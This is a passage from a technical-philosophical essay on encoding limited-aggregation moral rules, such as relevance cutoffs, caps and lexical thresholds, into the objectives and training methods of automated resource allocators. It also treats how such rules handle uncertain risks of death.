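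A ramp with a half-width of 0.01 reproduces all the intended verdicts. Severe impairments get their full weight against a death, and ten mild impairments total about 11.5, which exceeds the 11 of one severe impairment. Claims weaker than 9 get no weight against a death in a population of any size, so the designer doesn't have to adjust the gate as the population grows. The ramp has a slope of 50, compared with 68 for the steep sigmoid.

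*Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) points out that a steeper sigmoid always comes closer to the hard rule, so shapes can be compared fairly only if their steepness is limited. The ramp does better here, because a sigmoid with a maximum slope of 50 has a width of 0.005, and ten severe impairments then total only 97, too little to outweigh a death.

The ramp moves the effective cutoff. With the lower end at a ratio of 0.09, claims of strength 9.1 have a weight of 0.05, and 220 of them outweigh a death. Walen's proposal requires the weight to reach zero exactly at 0.1, so the whole ramp would have to be above that point. The ramp would then be about twice as steep, because it must reach full weight by a ratio of about 0.1099 if ten mild impairments are still to outweigh a severe one.

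Exact zeros can cause the optimiser to get stuck. Suppose a treatment for severe impairment comes in continuous doses, and the strength of the claim it satisfies rises from 0 to 11 as the dose increases. When this claim is weighed against a death, the ramp stays at zero until the strength reaches 9. An optimiser that starts from no treatment therefore has a slope of zero and never increases the dose, even if ten full treatments would outweigh the death. Neural networks have the same problem when a unit's output is flat at zero, which Paulus and colleagues call the "dying ReLU problem". Their curved ramps remove the two corners and keep the exact zeros, but have the same flat stretch.

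Straight-through estimation keeps the leak out of the score by calculating the score with the hard rule and only the slopes with a soft one. The slopes can still lead the search towards a plan that the hard rule rejects. Paulus and colleagues warn of another problem when an objective multiplies two such functions, for example a relevance weight and a benefit that counts only above some floor. If the designer applies the method to each function separately, the hard value of one multiplies the slope of the other and can turn it back to zero. Applying the method to the whole product avoids this.

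### Capping a group's total

Instead of reducing each weak claim's weight to zero, a designer can return to the kind of cap that Steuwer criticises, but apply it only to the weak claims as a group. Let *T* be the total strength of the satisfied claims below some line, such as mild impairments and headaches. The objective counts them as

*Q* · (1 − exp(−*T*/*Q*)),

which is close to *T* when *T* is small and never exceeds the cap *Q*. Deaths and severe impairments add up as usual. With *Q* at 90, no number of mild impairments can outweigh a death at 100, while ten of them count for 11.2, just enough to outweigh one severe impairment.

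So a single score can satisfy Tomlin's three relations as he states them, with one stronger claim on one side. The earlier proof that a plain sum can't do so assumed that if ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, a hundred outweigh ten. That assumption fails under the cap, where a hundred mild impairments count for 66 and ten severe ones for 110. Even a billion mild impairments can't outweigh nine severe ones. The cap gets the small comparisons right by letting the exchange rate change as both groups grow together, so anyone who thinks the rate should stay the same will think the cap gets the large comparisons wrong.

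A cap gives up additivity, because the value of treating someone then depends on how many others the system treats, not only on that person's claim or the competing ones. Hart argues that relevance views can reject even a weak form of additivity, and that a supposedly fatal dilemma for these views depends on assuming that weak form. But a relevance view rejects additivity because some claims are irrelevant to others, whereas a cap applies even when every claim is equally strong.

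A system that uses this objective must also apply one cap to all the weak claims in the country. If mild impairments and headaches each have their own cap of 90, together they can count for 180 and outweigh a death. The same happens if two regions apply the cap separately and someone adds up their scores.

The exponential cap also causes a numerical problem. The slope of the capped total is exp(−*T*/*Q*), so after the system has treated a thousand mild impairments, the next one adds less than two millionths as much as the first. After about 2,800, the computed total in double precision is exactly 90, and treating anyone else does not increase it, even if money is left. Fractional formulas such as *QT*/(*Q* + *T*) flatten out more slowly. But for ten mild impairments to outweigh a severe one under this formula, *Q* would have to exceed 132, and enough mild impairments would then outweigh a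 death. A designer who wants ten mild impairments to outweigh a severe one, but no number of them to outweigh a death, could use the exponential cap and spend any leftover money in a second round, as with the two-step lexical rule.

### Choosing between a gradual and a sharp cutoff

The best reason to prefer a gradual cutoff is that strengths are estimates, so a small change in one may be a measurement error. With the million claims of strength 10, raising one patient's strength from 99.9 to 100.1 lowers the total by ten million under a hard cutoff, but by only about 135,000 under the sigmoid with a width of 0.0037. The smaller drop is still worth more than a thousand lives.

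Voorhoeve's test also gives a moral reason for weight to rise gradually above the cutoff, since it seems reasonable to give a claim that only just passes the test less weight than one that passes easily. Headaches fail the test, so this reason doesn't support giving them any weight against a death.

A designer might instead defend the sigmoid as an expression of doubt about where the cutoff lies. Paulus and colleagues interpret the output of a soft comparison as the probability that the hard comparison is true. On this reading, a width of 0.02 gives a probability of about 1 in 149 that a headache is relevant to a death. However, more than 99 percent of that probability comes from the part of the curve where the cutoff would be below zero, which is impossible. The result that 1.5 million headaches outweigh a life therefore comes from the long tail of a convenient formula, not from anyone's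 considered doubt.

Engineers usually set a gate's width by checking whether the optimiser makes steady progress. In an allocator, that width also determines whether ten or fifteen severe impairments outweigh a death. A trial with 1,000 people couldn't reveal the leak, because it takes 6,871 mild impairments to change a decision about one life. The system's documentation could therefore truthfully describe a relevance cutoff of 0.1 even though enough mild impairments would outweigh a life under the deployed objective. Ruan warns that a single aggregate objective can conceal who gains, who loses and whether losses cross irreversible thresholds. He proposes keeping the separate values primary and any single score open to audit.

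An audit of a smooth gate can start with the crossover numbers for the common ailments, calculated for the population the system will serve. It is much easier to judge whether 6,871 mild impairments should outweigh a death than to judge whether a width of 0.02 is acceptable. The system can also use the smooth objective only to search, then compare the plans it finds under the exact rule. This keeps the leak from affecting the choice among those plans, but it can't recover a better plan that the search missed.

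## Training systems on objectives with thresholds

A smooth gate helps an optimiser search for one good allocation. An allocator that handles new applicants every day usually needs a policy instead, a function that takes information about the applicants and returns an allocation. Developers train a policy by adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers in a neural network. They use the gradient-based method described earlier, but each step uses a small random sample of cases, called a minibatch. The gradient is the list of the score's slopes with respect to all the parameters.

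A faulty slope can do more damage in training than in a single search. A planner can check one allocation under the exact rule before using it, but a trained policy will make decisions about people who weren't in the training data.

### Slopes that are missing or too large

A policy learns nothing from a claim with zero weight. Suppose every training case includes a dying patient. Mild impairments then never count, and the parameters that determine how the policy responds to them stay near their random starting values. On the first day when nobody is dying, mild impairments count, but the policy hasn't learned how to allocate treatment for them. Developers can prevent this by including enough training cases in which mild impairments count.

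Near the cutoff, the slopes are instead very large, as in the earlier example of a million claims of strength 10 against a death. If developers train the model that estimates strengths together with the policy, the slope for the dying patient's strength can be far larger than all the others, and the quickest way to raise the score is to underestimate how ill that patient is. Limiting the length of each step doesn't help much, because it shrinks all the slopes by the same factor. Treating the anchor as a fixed number is safer, because training then can't raise the score by changing it.

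### How the minibatch sets the anchor

If the software applies Anchor by Strength within each minibatch, the anchor depends on which applicants it happens to draw together.

Suppose there are 100 applicants, one dying and 99 with mild impairments. The policy can learn to fund either an operation for the dying patient or a clinic for all the mild impairments. With everyone in one batch, the mild impairments don't count, so the operation scores 100 and the clinic scores 0. Now suppose the software divides the applicants into ten minibatches of ten and adds up the scores. Nine people with mild impairments share a minibatch with the dying patient, so their claims still don't count. The other 90 are in minibatches where nobody is dying, so their claims count and total 108. The clinic now outscores the operation, and training favours it.

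| Minibatch size | Mild impairments that count | Score for the clinic | Score for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 108 | 100 |

Reshuffling the applicants between rounds changes which people the rule excludes, but the rule still excludes nine, so longer training doesn't correct the error. Reducing the minibatch size from 20 to 10 to save memory would reverse the policy's priorities.

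In a large population the error is close to its maximum. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024) uses minibatches of 256 search queries. If one applicant in 10,000 is dying, about 97.5 percent of minibatches of 256 applicants contain no dying person, so mild impairments count in nearly all of them. A minibatch would need about 30,000 applicants to have a 95 percent chance of including someone who is dying.

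The remedy is to find the anchor in the full reference population and supply it to every minibatch. This is simple for Anchor by Strength. Under Anchor by Competition, the anchor depends on the rival plan, so the software has to update it as the policy changes.

A policy that handles applicants one at a time has a similar difficulty, because it would need the strongest claim so far as an input to apply a relevance cutoff. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives an algorithm with a comparable requirement. It handles ranked goals in which one cost is the largest value met along a route, and it has to include the largest value so far in its description of the current situation, even while it optimises goals that are ordinary sums.

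### Sharpening the gate during training

A designer can start training with a wide gate and narrow it in stages. At a width of 0.02, a claim of strength 5 against a death has about a quarter of the slope it would have in a plain sum. At a width of 0.0037, it has only 0.00002 of that slope. Starting wide therefore lets the policy learn about weak claims early, and narrowing the gate brings the final objective close to the intended rule.

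A similar method provably works for concave objectives. In *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, Do and Usunier (2022) make the amount of smoothing at step *t* proportional to 1/√*t*. After *T* steps, the score falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant divided by √*T*, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. With an objective that is smooth from the start, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*.

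A relevance gate isn't concave, so the proof doesn't apply, and early training can leave the policy stuck on the wrong allocation. Suppose ten patients with severe impairments compete for treatment with one who is dying. When the gate's width is 0.02, the ten claims total only 68, so the policy learns to save the dying patient and leave the ten untreated. Once the width is narrowed to 0.0037, treating all ten fully would score 103, but giving them a small dose barely raises the score, so the policy doesn't change. A designer should rerun the training from several starting points and compare the resulting policies under the exact rule.

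### Constraints with multipliers

Another approach turns the stronger claims into a constraint. Let *J*₁ be the expected total of satisfied upper-tier claims and *J*₂ the same for the lower tier. The software maximises *J*₂ subject to *J*₁ ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a target. It does so by maximising

*J*₂ + *λ*(*J*₁ − *τ*).

The multiplier *λ* rises while *J*₁ is below the target and falls while *J*₁ is above it, but never goes below zero. In convex problems with suitable step sizes, the average of the solutions approaches the best one that meets the target. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, and any policy can miss the target during training while the multiplier adjusts.

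In the earlier health service example, $100 million could add 1.2 million to the lower-tier total or 22,000 to the upper-tier total, so the two uses score equally when *λ* is about 55. The best policy spends everything on the lower tier when *λ* is just below that value and everything on the upper tier when it is just above, so training can swing between the two instead of settling on a mixture that just meets the target.

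The designer also risks setting the target too low or too high. Suppose a budget could save 100,000 lives, for a total benefit of 10 million, but the designer sets *τ* at 9.9 million. Once the policy has met the target, the last 1,000 lives add nothing to the objective. If the designer sets *τ* above 10 million, no policy can meet it, and *λ* keeps rising. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that software can handle a ranked list of such targets by adding them in order of importance until no policy can meet them all, which requires solving up to one constrained problem per goal.

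### Thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error a policy for choosing sequences of actions that lead to higher rewards. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted this in 1998 to goals with a fixed order of importance. Each goal except the last has a threshold, above which further gains don't count. The method compares two policies first on min(*J*₁, *τ*₁), where *J*₁ is a policy's score on the first goal and *τ*₁ is that goal's threshold. If the policies tie, it compares them on min(*J*₂, *τ*₂), and so on.

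The 1998 algorithm modifies Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward *Q* from taking each action in each situation. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the modified version, which caps *Q* at *τ* by replacing it with min(*τ*, *Q*). The algorithm keeps only the actions with the highest capped value for the most important goal, filters these by the next goal, and then picks the remaining action that is best for the last goal.

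Ordinary Q-learning finds the best policy under standard conditions because its estimates satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. Tercan and Prabhu explain that this equation fails for thresholded goals, so Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. They demonstrate this in a small maze where the main goal is to reach the exit and the secondary goal is to avoid penalty squares. Only the exit gives a reward, and the method discounts more distant rewards. Every action except the last step to the exit is therefore worth less than the threshold, so the penalty squares never affect which action the policy selects. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, so the main goal no longer favors actions that lead to the exit.

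A later variant accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that the variant finds the right route through this maze only if each step of delay reduces a reward to less than about 62 percent of its previous value. Developers usually set this figure close to 100 percent.

Vamplew and colleagues had found another failure in 2011, which matters more for an allocator. The algorithm ignores rewards already received, so it can fail when rewards for the main goal arrive before the end of the task. A health service, for example, saves lives throughout the year. If it met its annual target in June, such a policy would keep working towards the target in July as if it had saved nobody.

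More recent work often puts the thresholds into the reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to generate scientific ideas, using a checklist of nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise the reward counts all nine items, to provide a fuller signal early in training. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items scores 7, the highest possible reward. An allocator with the same kind of formula could score higher by leaving some severe claims unmet.

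### Projecting the lower-priority gradient

Policy gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation because they adjust the policy's parameters directly. For ranked goals, the software can compute a separate gradient for each goal and remove the part of a lower-priority gradient that would harm a higher-priority goal. Let *g*₁ be the gradient for the upper tier and *g*₂ the gradient for the lower. If their inner product *g*₁ · *g*₂ is negative, the two conflict, and the software replaces *g*₂ with

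*g*₂ − (*g*₁ · *g*₂)*g*₁/‖*g*₁‖².

For example, if *g*₁ is (1, 0) and *g*₂ is (−1, 1), the result is (0, 1), which is at right angles to *g*₁ and so leaves the upper tier unchanged to a first approximation. If the two tiers compete for a fixed budget and nothing else, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the result is zero, so the lower tier gets nothing, as under a fixed lexical threshold. Even when the method works perfectly, it protects only the total for the upper tier, so it can still let one patient die to save another.

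The first-order guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps. If the upper-tier objective is curved like a dome, any finite step at right angles to its gradient lowers it slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the new direction to make an angle of at most 90° − Δ with the gradient of every more important objective, where Δ is a safety margin. They prove that if every objective is concave and smooth and the steps are small enough, each step improves the current objective without lowering any more important one, until no direction meets the angle requirement.

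They tested the method on two small mazes with ten random starting points each. In one maze the main goal gave rewards along the way, and seven of the ten runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time. In the other, where only the exit gave a reward for the main goal, four of the ten did. The third task was to find a particular fruit in a tree of choices, where six nutrients were the ranked goals. Thresholded Q-learning and ordinary projection both failed, and the new method succeeded only with a suitable Δ.

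*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes projection less dependent on tuning. Among the directions that don't harm any other goal, the method picks the one closest to the lowest-priority gradient. This direction is often at right angles to a higher-priority gradient, so the more important goal stops improving. Each step therefore considers only the top *N* goals, with *N* chosen at random, so that the method targets every goal for improvement at some steps.

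They compared four methods on a simulated map where an agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The baselines included Tercan and Prabhu's method and a multiplier method that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. A harder version had two goals, one ranked above the other. The table gives averages over ten random starting points after a million steps.

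| Method | Obstacle score (0 is best) | Return from one goal | Most important task failed with two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | −19 | 714 | Reaching the second goal |
| Skalse and colleagues' multipliers | −20 | 740 | Avoiding the obstacle |
| New method without random *N* | −12 | 704 | Reaching the first goal |
| New method | 0 | 427 | None |

When there was one goal, the three methods that hit the obstacle all earned higher returns from the goal than the method that avoided it. A developer who looked only at those returns would have chosen the wrong policy. Qiu and colleagues attribute the multiplier method's failure to its sensitivity to settings.

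The results are less reassuring on a second task, a simulated humanoid with 17 controllable joints. The priorities, in order, were to stay upright, move forward and save energy. Compared with ordinary training on a weighted sum, the new method raised the forward reward from 62 to 108, but the reward for staying upright fell from 571 to 543. That drop is within the variation between runs, but it shows that a ranked method can do no better than a weighted sum on the goal it ranks highest. Qiu and colleagues explain that only part of the training time is spent on that goal.

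Their convergence theorem has a related weakness. It limits the step size to a multiple of *g*ᵢ · *d*, where *d* is the chosen direction and *g*ᵢ is the gradient for any one of the goals. If *d* is at right angles to a more important gradient, this product is zero, so the step size must be zero too. This often happens when goals conflict. Tercan and Prabhu's safety margin avoids the problem by keeping the product positive.

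Three papers from 2026 vary what the projection protects:

- *ORPG* (2026) combines the projected gradient with the main goal's own gradient, so the main goal keeps improving at the rate it would have alone, to a first approximation. The complete rule covers only two goals.
- *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) removes from each gradient everything that overlaps with a higher-priority one, and works in a smaller space of directions because projection in the full parameter space is expensive.
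- *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) projects the primary gradient instead and guarantees progress on the secondary goals, which it assumes are convex.

A designer who wants to protect the dying should be careful with the last of these, because its guarantee applies to the secondary goals. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes an older method, PCGrad, which adjusts every gradient against all the others and averages the results, so it gives no goal priority.

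Projection can handle a few tiers but not a separate goal for each person. Qiu and colleagues' solver takes about 1 millisecond per search with one goal region on the map and about 3 seconds with 100. They also assume a fixed order of goals. This suits a lexical threshold but not a relative cutoff, under which mild impairments rank below severe ones only when someone is dying.

### Ordered weighted averages for thousands of people

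The tests of projection and thresholded reinforcement learning described above used mazes and simulated movement, not allocation among many people. The largest relevant tests come from recommender systems, which distribute attention among users and the makers of songs, films or web pages. These tests use ordered weighted averages, which work like the rank-discounted sum discussed earlier with *g*(*u*) = *u*, except that the weights can fall at any rate:

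*G*(*u*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*₍ᵢ₎, with *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ … ≥ *w*ₙ.

A person's slope is the weight of their rank, so it jumps whenever two people change places. Do and Usunier smooth these jumps by blending the weights of people at similar levels, and then repeat four steps:

1. Sort everyone by their current level and compute the blended weights.
2. Use these weights to score each item for each user.
3. Rank the items for each user by score.
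4. Move the current plan part of the way towards the new rankings, and reduce the smoothing.

Computing the blended weights for *n* people takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. The method sorts the whole population together, so it avoids the minibatch problem.

They tested it on music recommendations for about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists, and on film recommendations with 15,000 users and 15,000 films. Their method achieved better trade-offs between users' total benefit and equal exposure for artists or films than several baselines, including one that equalised exposure by reducing its standard deviation. This was expected, because the method directly optimised the measures used to judge it. Without smoothing, the score stalled below the best value on the music data and reached the best value more slowly on the film data. With smoothing, the method took 5,000 steps for music and 50,000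 for films, compared with 1,000 and 5,000 for the baselines with smooth objectives.

These experiments show that rank-based weights are practical for thousands of people, but the weights tested don't express partial aggregation. One set falls evenly from 1 for the worst off to 1/*n* for the best off. With these weights, it takes about 20,000 headaches among otherwise healthy people to outweigh a death, only twice as many as under a plain sum. Another set counts only the worst-off quarter of users, which raises the number to about 40,000. Steeper weights could protect the dying person, but changes in nearly everyone else's welfare would then barely affect the objective.

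Do and Usunier take each user's preferences as given, but Dinh and colleagues train a neural network to predict how relevant each web page is to a search. An optimiser then uses the predictions to produce a ranking that balances relevance against an ordered weighted average of exposure across groups. The training loss is the drop in the objective's value, measured with the true relevance scores, from ranking by predicted scores rather than true ones. To estimate the gradient of this loss, the software subtracts the best ranking for the true scores from the best ranking for a combination of predicted and true scores. It can compute the best ranking for the true scores before training begins.

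The experiments used 10,000 training queries from a Microsoft dataset, with lists of 20 to 100 pages, and a second dataset from Yahoo. Two baselines added a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. They produced relevant rankings, but some were very unfair because the penalty applied only on average. A third baseline, SPOFR, enforced fairness as a hard constraint. It kept unfairness about as low as Dinh and colleagues' method did, but took more than ten times as long on long lists. With more than two groups, SPOFR usually found no solution. Dinh and colleagues' method handled up to seven groups, although enforcing fairness among more groups reduced relevance further.

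Although there are thousands of queries, each optimisation covers one list of at most 100 pages in at most seven groups. Dinh and colleagues note that training treats each query independently, so the method can't enforce fairness across users. An allocator trained this way could share benefits fairly within each batch of applicants while neglecting the worst-off people in the country. *End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) extends the approach to resource allocation, again using ordered weights rather than a relevance cutoff.

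## Uncertain benefits and repeated decisions

A trained allocator works from predictions, which are rarely certain. It might estimate, for example, that a patient has a 3 percent chance of dying without treatment. It also makes thousands of decisions in a row. The rules described so far mostly assume known benefits and a single choice.

Death has a strength of 100, so a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death has an expected loss of 0.01, the same strength as a headache. A plain sum gives the risk that weight and needs no other information. A rule with a relevance cutoff also has to classify the claim. If a small risk of death is a weak claim, it doesn't count against a certain death, however many people face the risk. If it is a claim to be saved from death, which may turn out not to be needed, it always counts.

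### Ex ante and ex post relevance

Philosophers call the two main answers ex ante and ex post. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) describes an ex ante rule as adding up the relevant expected harms, and an ex post rule as taking the expected value of the total relevant harm.

To apply either rule, a system lists the ways the uncertain facts could turn out, called states, and gives each a probability. The ex ante rule averages each person's gains and losses across the states, tests these averages for relevance, and adds up those that pass. The ex post rule tests the claims within each state for relevance, adds up those that pass, and then averages the totals across the states.

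The ex ante rule needs only each person's own probabilities, but the ex post rule also needs information about which harms would occur together. Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, and the system can either protect them or cure headaches. If the risks are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person would die, and headaches count only in the other 37 percent of cases, so about 27,000 headaches are needed to outweigh the risk. If all 10,000 would die together or not at all, about 10,000 headaches are enough, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

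### Certain deaths against small risks

Francis tests these views on a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. Removing the risk prevents 800 deaths in expectation. But under the ex ante rule, each New Yorker has a claim of only 0.01, compared with 100 for each Texan, so the New Yorkers' claims don't count and the system saves the Texans.

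The state-by-state ex post rule favors the New Yorkers. If the danger is real, they face death, so their claims are relevant to the Texans' claims, which also concern death. After discounting for probability, the New Yorkers' claims total 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans. Francis points out that many ex post views still favor the Texans, because on those views a small chance that anyone will die creates only small claims.

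In a second case, a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. The system can save either all 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker again has a one-in-ten-thousand risk, so under the ex ante rule the system saves Ted. Francis thinks this verdict is surely false, and gives a more extreme case in which a lottery will pick a trillion of the quintillion people on other planets to die. Each of them has a one-in-a-million risk, so under the ex ante rule the system would save Ted's left hand rather than the trillion people.

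A defender of the rule can reply that describing the first lottery as 800 deaths assumes the conclusion, since the choice only exposes eight million people to a small risk. Francis answers that both descriptions are true. Johann Frick adds a separate set of moral reasons, based on well-being, that can favor the 800. But as Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, if those reasons simply add up, enough headaches can again outweigh a death. If they don't, Frick still needs a theory of when reasons add up, which is the original problem.

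This matters for any allocator that chooses between treatment and prevention. With a cutoff of 0.1, a risk of death has to reach 10 percent before it is relevant to a certain death. A screening programme that removed a 1 percent risk of death for a million people would be expected to prevent 10,000 deaths, but the ex ante rule would give it no weight against one patient who was already dying. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically produce extremely weak claims on both ex ante and ex post views.

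### Risks that people would accept

Ex post views have trouble with risks that are in everyone's interest. In the standard example, a health service can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, but the vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. We assume that every unvaccinated child would catch the disease and that each child's claim to avoid it has a strength of 5. The ex ante rule subtracts about 0.0001 from each child's benefit of 5 and approves the vaccine. The ex post rule considers the roughly 100 children who will almost certainly die from the vaccine, and a claim of 5 doesn't count against theirs. The system therefore rejects a vaccine that every child would have reason to want.

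Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine will turn out to have been against the interests of the children who die. A second objection concerns consistency. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. The allocator can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Someone will almost certainly die if the lottery goes ahead, so the broken fingers are irrelevant on ex post views, just as they would be if one person held all 99 million tickets. But if Bill were the only entrant and held one ticket, preventing the broken fingers would clearly be permissible.

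Bill's risk is the same whether or not others enter the lottery, so on the ex post view the fingers become irrelevant only because other people share that risk. Francis argues that this abandons the reason for limiting aggregation, which was to compare people one at a time. Michael Otsuka replies that the eventual victim is a real person with a strong claim, even if nobody can yet say who it is. Francis answers that each of the 99 million entrants faces only a tiny risk, and nobody else exists to hold the strong claim. Steuwer also argues that an ex post theory based on individual claims faces a dilemma, which strengthens the case for the ex ante view.

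Walen thinks it is a mistake to use one model of risk for every case. Sometimes everyone's claims align at the time of the decision, because anyone who might later have a conflicting claim has a duty to waive it for the others' sake. Walen assesses these cases ex ante. If there is a known conflict and no such duty, he assesses the case ex post. A policy-maker who merely affirms that people's individual choices are permissible needs no separate social view of risk. A policy-maker who regulates to deal with an emergent problem is acting at a particular time, and should use whichever model suits that act. A designer who followed Walen would have to record whether the people affected by each decision have conflicting claims, and use that record to select the formula.

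Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes comparing both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under.

### Discounting weight but not relevance

Francis proposes separating three meanings of "strength": how much a claim adds to the total, how well it stays relevant against stronger claims, and how far it makes weaker claims irrelevant. A claim based on a small risk of death adds little to the total and does little to make other claims irrelevant, but it stays relevant against any other claim because the person might lose their life.

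An option's score is Σ *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is person *i*'s expected loss without help. The weight *r*ᵢ is 1 if *h*ᵢ ≥ *c* · *t* and 0 otherwise, where *h*ᵢ is the worst harm the person might suffer, not discounted by its probability, *c* is the relevance cutoff, and *t* is the largest expected loss among the competing claims. The New Yorkers each have an *h* of 100, so all eight million count, and their total of 80,000 exceeds the Texans' 10,000.

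The table compares the three rules. The last two cases use the example strengths.

| Choice | Ex ante | State-by-state ex post | Discount weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 certain deaths, or a 1-in-10,000 chance of eight million | The 100 | The eight million | The eight million |
| One certain death, or 800 people drawn from eight million | The one | The 800 | The 800 |
| Whether to vaccinate the 100 million children | Yes | No | Yes |
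| A 99 percent risk of death, or a million certain headaches | The death | The headaches | The death |
| One death drawn by lot from 40 million people, or 30 million headaches | The headaches | The death | The headaches |

The last row shows the main drawback of Francis's proposal. One person will certainly die, but nobody in particular faces more than a one-in-40-million risk, so the proposal counts the headaches, and together they outweigh the death. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to give identified people absolute priority over headaches while letting headaches outweigh an equally certain death whose victim nobody can identify. Francis replies that an identified person has a powerful complaint about being abandoned that nobody in the lottery has.

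Francis also argues that intuitions about the two cases differ. In-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 percent of the world economy. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, pollution from making these systems kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year, yet few people think the industry must close. If the factories that make them instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, it would seem much more plausible that the factories must close.

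The definition of *h* causes another problem for an automated system, because almost every minor complaint has some remote chance of being fatal. If a painkiller has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a fatal stroke, the worst harm that a person with a headache might suffer without it is death. Every headache then passes the relevance test, and 10,000 of them outweigh a certain death. A designer could avoid this by splitting each claim into its possible harms and testing them separately. The headache would fail the test, and the risk of a stroke would pass with a weight of 0.0000001, so it would take more than a billion such people to outweigh one death.

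The system also has to choose how to describe the people at risk, because the description affects the size of their claims. In Francis's example, Superman will die of a virus, and he is equally likely to be Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. He has a claim of 100 under the description "Superman", but if the decision-maker uses legal names, Kent and Wayne each have a claim of 50, which excludes fewer of their neighbours' claims. Francis proposes using descriptions that match each person's own estimate of their risk, but this applies only when the decision-maker and the people affected have the same information. An allocator with a predictive model and incomplete medical records rarely has the same information as the people it affects.

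### Lexical priority under risk

A rule with a fixed line also has to combine priority with probability, and the order matters. Suppose the system first averages the upper-tier benefits over all the states and then gives the result priority over the lower tier. Any change in anyone's chance of death, however small, then takes precedence over all the lower-tier claims combined. Lazar notes that people take ibuprofen for minor headaches and then drive, although its rare side effects could cause a fatal accident. A system with this rule would forbid that. Since nearly every plan slightly changes someone's risk of death, the lower tier would almost never affect the system's choices.

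Lazar shows that the system fails in the opposite direction if it instead applies the priority within each state and then averages the scores. Suppose Xavier has a 99 percent risk of death, and there is a 10 percent chance that a billion other people will get headaches. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000. Preventing a headache is worth 1, but only in states where Xavier's life isn't at stake.

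Treating Xavier therefore scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. (Lazar's table gives 999,000, which doesn't affect the result.) There is a 0.1 percent chance that Xavier is safe and the others need help, so treating the others scores 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000, which is higher. However close Xavier's risk is to certainty, enough headaches will outweigh it. The same thing happens in the fourth row of the table above.

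Lazar's solution starts from how much risk a person could be required to bear for others. Nobody has to accept a 90 percent risk of death to prevent any number of headaches, so headaches don't count against such a risk. But someone might have to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death to prevent nine million headaches. The rule compares each person's risk with the expected total of the relevant harms on the other side. In one of Lazar's examples, it favors protecting ten million people from a one-in-a-million risk of death (ten expected deaths) over protecting one person from a 50 percent risk.

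The rule drops the requirement to compare people one at a time, which Francis wants to keep. It may also do little to limit aggregation in a large population. If many people face tiny risks of death and many others face headaches, there may be no protected claims on either side, and the system would then minimise total expected harm, just as it would without the rule. This would often happen with population-wide policies.

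### Horton's corridor

A risk that is acceptable to take once may not be acceptable to take a million times. Horton bases his argument against partial aggregation on this idea, and Wu sets out the argument step by step in *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021).

Someone has to walk down a long corridor with a zillion rooms on each side, where a zillion is any sufficiently large number. Each room on the left contains a person with a headache, and each room on the right contains someone else. Between each pair of rooms is a button that cures the headache on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end there is a draw, and the holder of the winning ticket, if there is one, dies. The argument has five premises:

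1. It would be permissible to press a single button on its own. People drive to buy aspirin for others, although this puts strangers at a tiny risk of death.
2. It would be wrong to cure all the headaches in one act that kills a random person on the right.
3. Each button in the corridor is morally like a single button on its own, so it is permissible to press it.
4. If it is permissible to press each button, it is permissible to press them all.
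5. If it is permissible to press them all, it is permissible to choose the same outcome in one act.

The first premise and the last three imply that the single act is permissible, which contradicts the second premise. Wu also gives versions in which one must press each button, because the principles linking single choices to sequences differ for duties and permissions.

The second premise is false under both the ex ante rule and Francis's proposal. In the single act, each person on the right faces only a one-in-a-zillion risk, so the headaches count. Anyone who accepts an ex post rule has to reject one of the last three premises.

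### Three choices among six islands

Wu shows that the same conflict arises without risk. Suppose 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, at any scale, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer knows in advance that they will face three choices, each between two islands, and that no one lives on more than one island.

| Day | First island | Second island | Required choice |
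|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
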